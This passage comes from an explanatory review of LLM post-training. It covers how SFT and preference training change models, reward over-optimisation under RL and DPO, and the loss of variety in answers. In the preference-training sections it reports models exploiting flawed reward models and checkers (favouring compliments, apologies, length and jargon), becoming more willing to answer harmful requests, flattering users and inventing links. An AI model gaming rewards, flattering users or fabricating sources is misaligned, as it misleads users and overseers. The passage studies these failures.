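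On GSM8K, the base models alone solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 545 bytes (4,358 bits), about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better.

On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, out of 100. Instruction following needed more information. It was tested with IFEval, which uses instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. The models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

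This definition settles several disputes that were partly about what to count. The arguments from small datasets, small corrections and good prompts are now compatible, because each supplies a short program. Prompts worked best at the shortest program lengths, training examples at intermediate lengths and LoRA at the longest. The gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found with more data are also consistent with the hypothesis, because a higher performance target can require a longer program. Retraining only the output layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives, so the gap that Chen and colleagues found in maths is weak evidence that maths requires a lot of new information.

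Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be to count as superficial. They also could not estimate the complexity of a task without a model, so they could not measure how much information the model contributes.

Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. For the post-trained version, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain. Part of this effect may arise because the post-training data included the training examples for both GSM8K and IFEval. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3.

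*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes two ways that post-training can improve a model. It can raise the probability of behaviours the model could already produce, or add behaviours it could not produce before. The paper argues that SFT can do either, depending on the quality of the demonstrations.

### Changing which information reaches the answer

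SFT can also change more than a model's style, even when it adds no knowledge. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions, then compared the classifiers' results with the models' own answers. In every model, the classifiers separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, both with and without a "not". Several base models still answered badly when asked whether the statements were true, and post-training corrected their answers.

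The classifiers could also distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models could not do so in their answers. On this task, post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints saved after each stage, the decline happened during SFT.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a set of fine-tuning data. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but in chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. The results are consistent with knowledge coming from pre-training, but they also show that a small set of examples can determine how a model uses that knowledge, and that a use which works on one kind of text can fail on another.

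### Higher loss, better answers

InstructGPT's answers kept improving after its held-out loss began to worsen, so Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score. LIMA's training followed a similar pattern. As training continued, perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss per token) rose on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, but so did ChatGPT's ratings of the model's responses. Zhou and colleagues chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 test prompts.

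A model's accuracy can improve while its loss gets worse. Suppose a model answers three questions, each with two options, by picking the option it gives the higher probability. At first, it gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45, so it gets only the first question right, and its mean loss is (0.51 + 0.80 + 0.80)/3, or 0.70. After more training, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.01. The model now gets two questions right, which doubles its accuracy, but its mean loss has risen to (0.01 + 0.11 + 4.61)/3, or 1.57. A wrong choice lowers accuracy by the same amount however confident the model is, but the loss on that question grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero.

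*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the same pattern in pre-training. The models' preference for right answers over wrong ones on multiple-choice tests kept growing even as their loss on held-out text rose.

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, trained models for 20 epochs on only 2,000 passages of fiction, until the training loss was almost zero. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on other texts rose from 13 to 103. The researchers then had the original and the retrained model continue new passages, always choosing the most probable next token. Human raters judged the original model's longer continuations at least as good as the real text in 25.6% of cases, and the retrained model's in 42.9%. Fewer than 2% of the retrained models' texts copied more than ten tokens in a row from the training passages.

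Carlsson and colleagues attribute the high perplexity to sharper predictions. The average probability of the model's first choice rose from 48% to 74%, which left less for other words a human author might use. The improvement in the text is partly due to the way it was generated, because base models often repeat themselves when they always take the most probable token. Sampling from the likelier tokens brought the original model to 38.5%, much closer to the retrained one. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) relates the phenomenon to benign overfitting and argues that it involves more than memorisation.

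A rising loss can still be a warning. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 maths examples and compared the versions saved after three and ten epochs. The later version had more than four times the perplexity on GSM8K but about the same accuracy, 76.4% against 75.6%. On six other tests, it averaged 58.1% against 60.2%. When the researchers added a harmless sentence to the prompt, such as a promise to work through the problem together, its accuracy was 72.4% against 74.1%. These differences are small, and a single science test accounts for about half of the drop on the six tests, but they suggest that a developer who watches only accuracy on familiar problems could miss some of the damage.

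### Facts the model does not know

Demonstrations often contain facts that the base model never learned. If one of the thousand cooking answers gives the history of an obscure regional dish, SFT trains the model to state that history whether or not pre-training covered it. A common worry is that this teaches models to hallucinate, that is, to state false things fluently.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages hallucinations. They used short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first asked the model each question many times, with ten different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

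The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give the answers it already knew. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, it began to get other facts wrong. The researchers summarised the relationship as

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

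Accuracy is a percentage, the two Ns are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, and |D| is the size of the training set. When half the examples are unknown, fitting all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In that case, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the questions the base model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

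Either removing the unknown facts or stopping training early avoided most of the damage. Training on examples that the model got right only some of the time gave the best overall result, 43.6%, against 40.5% for examples that it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of examples changed how well the model could use what it already knew.

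One of the two main explanations for the errors is that SFT teaches a model to answer even when it lacks the knowledge. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in its unfamiliar training examples. If those responses are "I don't know", the model can learn to give that response instead. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled unknown facts with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training did not lower that accuracy.

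The other explanation is that new facts interfere with old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the earlier result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. The researchers then taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others with random codes as names. A million facts about the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but a million facts about the places with codes lowered it by at most 4. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowing, both sets of facts should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

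Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. After one training step on a new fact, the score of answer y for an old place changes by

$$\eta\,\big(u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar{u})\big)\,\big(k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here η is the size of the training step, and k_new and k_old are the model's internal representations of the two places. The vector u_y represents answer y, u_a represents the new fact's answer, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how much the two places' representations overlap, and plays the same role as the neural tangent kernel. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece as an answer for Milan, whereas learning that a random code is in Greece hardly affects the scores for Milan.

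The researchers reduced the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2 by penalising KL divergence from an earlier copy of the model, which still learned nearly as many new facts. A penalty on the distance the weights moved did not have this effect. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. The problem was milder with ordinary instruction data. After SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model's.

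Learning a fact through SFT also does not guarantee that the model can use it. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but 0% recall of new entities with uncommon names. Developers who want to add knowledge can instead put it in the prompt or continue training on documents.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried removing unknown facts from real demonstrations. They split 3,468 responses into separate claims and asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each factual claim. A teacher model then rewrote the responses without the claims that the base model could not recall consistently, about a fifth of the factual ones. After SFT on the original responses, Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the checkable claims in the model's biographies of 500 people,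 compared with 56.2% after SFT on the rewritten responses. The number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but the number of supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. The model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4.

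## Preference training and over-optimised rewards

SFT gives a model answers to imitate, while preference training also gives it answers to avoid. Most people can compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one, so preference judgements are relatively cheap to collect. But they cover only a tiny share of the responses a model could give. Training can also keep raising the model's score after its answers have started to get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

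### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Judges don't supply such numbers. Developers therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a judgement:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

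Here y_w is the response the judge preferred, and y_l is the one the judge rejected. The formula gives a probability of 50% if their scores are equal, 73% if y_w leads by 1, and 88% if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all the comparisons. For a single pair, this quantity is 0.31 when y_w leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

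The next step is to train the assistant with RL to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

π is the assistant being trained, and π_ref is the model it started from, usually the SFT model. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

### How the reward changes each probability

This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, the objective is

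$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The two sides are equal because r(y) is the same as β log e^{r(y)/β}. The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing by its total, Z, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

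We can write the objective in terms of π* as −β D_KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The second term is the same for every π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. The best model's probability for each response is therefore the old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers, whose original probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the rarest and worst answer has the highest reward. Suppose these are a full leek recipe, a vague one and a string of compliments without any recipe, and the reward model scores them 2, 1 and 3. The solution then gives the following probabilities:

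| β | Full recipe | Vague recipe | Compliments | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 67.6% | 24.9% | 7.5% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 69.6% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 14.2% | 0.1% | 85.7% | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation for reward improves the answers, because it mostly moves probability from the vague recipe to the full one. Strong optimisation concentrates almost all the probability on a single answer, which reduces variety, and in this case that answer is the wrong one.

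The reward model in this example would look accurate in an ordinary test. If a developer sampled pairs of different answers from the starting model, the reward model would rank 92% of them correctly, since compliments rarely appear. Its one large error, on the answer with a compliment, matters only once training has made that answer common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar error in practice, in a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

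### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which the optimisation never used.

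They optimised in two ways. One was RL without a KL penalty. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged: it generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of the selected responses from the original model has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84. Because small changes to a model raise the divergence roughly quadratically, Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as their measure of distance. Best-of-16 has a d of about 1.35. With the starting model's gold reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

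$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting each slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or about 147 samples per prompt, and the gain would be gone at d = 4. For RL, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^{a/b − 1}, where the gold reward is bd. If a were 1 and b were 0.5, the peak would be at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4. The RL curve can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

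The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Individual questions follow the formula less closely. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold reward of −0.34.

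Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold reward 1 point above average, and this expected gain keeps growing as the proxy score rises. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as responses move away from the ones it learned from. For instance, if the longer answer was always the better one in the comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

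With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked higher and began to fall later. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave a much higher one. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

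### How far to go, and what helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons allows a model to move. In their simplified model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and the gain over the starting model can't exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the logarithm is 5.3. A KL divergence above 5.3 then can't raise the limit on the gain, but it gives the model more room to exploit errors. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

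They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, which rises by only about 40% over that range. The trend persisted when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness. They used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation to RL, and did not train an assistant.

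A KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only made training converge sooner. The gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect was like that of early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping requires a way to recognise when the gold reward has peaked, such as human ratings, because the proxy score keeps rising.

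Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly. If judges compare the new model's responses and the developer retrains the reward model on those comparisons, the reward model can learn that compliments without a recipe are bad. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b d log k to the gold reward. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it must break down when the rounds become very short. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a cheaper alternative, updating the reward model during training using the assistant's internal states.

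Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose disagreement signals that a score is unreliable. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, though one reports that they did not eliminate it. An ensemble is most useful when its members make different mistakes. If the better answer in nearly every comparison contained more compliments, all the models might learn to reward compliments, and no disagreement would reveal the mistake.

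### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or RL. Rearranging the solution for π* gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss for the assistant itself:

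$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here Δ_w is how much the log-probability of the preferred response has risen since training began, and Δ_l is the same for the rejected response. Multiplying either change by β gives that response's implicit reward, which is positive if the response has become more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers this loss on a fixed set of pairs. The method became popular because it is much simpler than RL, and the preference stage of Olmo 3 uses it.

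DPO also over-optimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. As KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell, roughly along the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RL. With the loosest limits on KL divergence, models often performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Performance declined soonest in the smallest models.

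A developer could not have used the usual training statistics to find the best version. Within a given model size, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was not clearly related to the win rate. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline, so the models had exploited other features as well as length.

For example, suppose one judge prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. If A and B start with equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest whenever they stay equal, whether each has 50% or each has nearly zero and C takes the rest. In RL, the model would start to produce C and the reward model would have to score it, perhaps wrongly. DPO never samples C, so its data contain nothing that would lower C's probability.

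### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this for a small model, Pythia-410M. DPO lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses by 11.90 and of rejected ones by 26.35. If β is 0.1, a pair with these changes has a loss of 0.21, down from 0.69 at the start of training, although the preferred response is about 150,000 times less likely.

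Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where the probability goes when preference training makes the preferred answer less likely. In their simplest experiments, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

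They explain this by the vector that the output layer stores for each word. A word's score depends on how well its vector matches the model's internal state, and DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors had only one coordinate, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, so the state moves in the positive direction. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but both scores fall and the score of "Yes" rises.

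The same thing can happen with whole responses if the two in a pair have similar internal representations, as two differently worded refusals might. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose responses were most similar prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss to keep the preferred response's probability from falling.

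An SFT term can still keep the preferred response from becoming less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used one, and the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed within 0.1 of zero while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. The model therefore learned the preference almost entirely by making rejected responses less likely. The paper also cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original.

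Sampling preference pairs from the current model is another partial remedy. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), most of the harm comes from lowering the probability of responses that were already very unlikely, because this concentrates probability on the outputs that were already most likely. Responses that the model has just generated are rarely that unlikely.

A model can improve during DPO even as the preferred response's probability falls. Before DPO, developers often use SFT to train the model on the preferred responses. This makes those responses unusually likely, so almost any later change will lower their probability. In the Reddit experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as this probability fell, and got worse only after it had fallen further.

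### Flaws in the data and the checker

Newer training data still contain misleading patterns. Ettinger and colleagues observed that preference pipelines often favour wordy responses, and they reduced the length bias in the Olmo 3 preference pairs before training. This is a more direct fix than a KL penalty, which discourages every departure from the starting model, whether or not it improves the answers.

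The way developers generate preference pairs can add further patterns to the data. One inexpensive method takes every preferred response from a stronger model and every rejected response from a weaker one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that pairs from only two models let DPO increase its margins and ranking accuracy without a matching improvement in the trained model. Any consistent difference between the two models' responses, such as an opening phrase that one of them often uses, also predicts which response is preferred. A larger pool of models makes such shortcuts less reliable.

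Automatic checkers can be just as misleading as learned reward models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes RL with a flawed automatic reward for answers to legal questions. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points by the end of training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

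The decline began early in the 476-step run. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. Training software often reports this figure per token, in which case the divergence would be about 2 over a 300-token answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the distances in Gao and colleagues' curves. A KL limit loose enough to allow useful learning might still have allowed this failure. Stopping earlier would have reduced the drop in accuracy, but the checker needed correcting.

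### Tracing behaviour to individual pairs

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, tried to find such problems before training. They used Dolci, the set of preference pairs behind Olmo 3. They ran both responses in each pair through a model and used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to separate the model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. If a group of features was more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, they predicted that DPO would strengthen it.

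They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared its responses before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, and for 58% when the predictions were for a single type of prompt. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures do not measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

As predicted, DPO made several models more willing to answer harmful requests, although their general abilities improved. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* found the same pattern in Olmo 3 7B, which SFT made safer and DPO then made less safe. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces part of the change to preference pairs that present a harmful request as fiction. In these pairs, the preferred response accepts the fictional framing and answers, while the rejected one refuses.

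Bhalla and colleagues tested several fixes. Filtering removes the offending pairs. Reward shaping keeps them but subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

Here, s measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the improvement in general ability. With a large λ, reward shaping can teach the model the opposite of the unwanted behaviour, whereas filtering can only remove the data that teaches that behaviour.

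The researchers also found changes that few people would have thought to test for. The model praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, though its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed. It added more web links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. It also began readily writing fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

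These narrow habits were harder to correct. The best fixes reduced them on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial. Filtering out the fan-fiction pairs did not fully remove the habit. The earlier SFT data contained many more similar stories, and other preference pairs may have strengthened what the model learned from them.

In an account of the work published in September 2026, Ai2 (the Allen Institute) points out that the tracing required the individual pairs, the training recipes and copies of the model from each stage, which are all public for Olmo 3. Few outsiders could do the same for a model whose developer releases only the finished weights.

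Removing the training examples most associated with a behaviour may not prevent it. Rosser and Lee scored SFT examples for Olmo 3 7B by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. This worked for refusals but mostly failed for the other behaviours they chose, possibly because the model could still learn them from the many examples that remained.

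## The loss of variety in a model's answers

Strong optimisation for a reward can concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on one answer, even when several are equally good. SFT can have a similar effect. A model asked ten times for a joke about coffee may tell much the same joke each time. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, or most probable value, of a distribution. It matters for fiction, for questions on which people disagree, and for mathematics, where developers often sample many attempts at a problem.

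### Measuring variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured variety within and across prompts in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). To measure variety within prompts, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored each set and averaged the scores. To measure it across prompts, they took one answer to each prompt and scored those answers as a single set. A model that opens every reply with the same compliment, for example, loses variety both within and across prompts.

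They scored each set in three ways. For wording, they counted the distinct words and short phrases, correcting for length. For meaning, they used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns each text into a vector, and subtracted the average similarity between the vectors from 1. For logic, another model compared sentences from different answers, and the score rose when sentences contradicted each other and fell when one implied another. Sixteen differently worded recipes for the same dish would score high on wording and low on meaning.

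These scores can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories from the base and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B. The wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They also estimated that the number of truly different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

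### Fewer wrong answers or fewer good ones

If a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum, at least 15 are wrong, and training should remove them. Karouzos and colleagues separated this desirable loss of variety from the loss of good answers by measuring how much the answers differed in meaning, both across all 16 and across only the correct ones. On IFEval's checkable instructions, 83% of the fall in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% in maths, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another.

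Variety among correct answers is useful in majority voting, where a developer samples many answers and keeps the most common one. Two versions of Olmo 3 each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems at the first attempt. Voting among 16 answers added 15 percentage points for the version whose correct answers were twice as varied, and 7 for the other. But voting lowered every model's accuracy on questions built around popular misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

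A model's answers can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared models' outputs with the texts they were meant to resemble and found that some models' outputs varied more than those texts did.

### Better summaries that are more alike

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RL against a reward model. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries. The RL model did better than the SFT model on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were out of distribution. But the 16 summaries it wrote of each post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The two models differed less in how much their summaries varied across posts, and the score for logical variety hardly changed.

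The reward model can't fully explain the loss of variety, because when the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, variety across posts was about as high as with SFT alone, or higher. A stronger KL penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model, but it lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety within prompts. These results cover only short summaries. In early tests on general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful differences in variety, possibly because their measures work poorly on long answers.

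### Which stage narrows the answers

Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B through three training routes, using 15 tasks and 16 answers per prompt. The table shows how much the distance in meaning between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Version | SFT | Preference training | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
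| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL applied directly to the base model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The figures for the instruct version need some care because its SFT started from the reasoning version's SFT model. That model had kept only 38% of the base model's variety, and the instruct version's SFT raised this to 62%. Preference training then caused the largest drop in variety of any stage in the instruct version's training.

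The six models trained with RL alone kept a median of 94%, but they had improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the reasoning version. Their stories were as varied as the base model's but no better. An AI judge preferred the reasoning and instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. These results are therefore weak evidence that RL preserves variety while making a model as good as those versions.

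Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found a fall at every stage in the older OLMo 2 7B. They had a separate base model read ten answers to a prompt in a row and measured how well it could predict the last one. If the answers resemble each other, the earlier ones make the last easier to predict. Their score is

$$D = C\,a_n,\qquad C=2^{-h}$$

Here a_n is the number of bits per byte needed to encode the last answer after the others, and h is the average number needed for each answer on its own. The factor C keeps gibberish, which is always hard to predict, from scoring high. The average score on 150 general prompts was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after preference training and 0.281 after RL. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the fall.

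The two studies' findings can be reconciled. SFT started from a base model for both OLMo 2 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3, and it caused most of the loss in both. The instruct version of Olmo 3 differs mainly because its SFT started from a model whose answers already lacked variety, though differences in the training data may also contribute.

The choice of measure probably does not explain the fall in OLMo 2, since Khoriaty and colleagues also saw it with the older scores for wording and meaning. However, their new score mixes variety with predictability. If ten answers have nothing in common, a_n equals h, so the score is 0.5 when h is 1 and 0.43 when h is 0.7. More predictable prose can therefore lower the score even if the answers are just as different from each other.

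Differences in sampling may explain why variety of wording fell in OLMo 2 but often rose in Olmo 3. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled from the models' unaltered probabilities and cut the answers to equal lengths of at most 100 tokens. Karouzos and colleagues used full answers and a setting that favours likely tokens, which can make a base model repeat itself. Applying both procedures to both models would show how much these differences matter.

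### Why training narrows the answers

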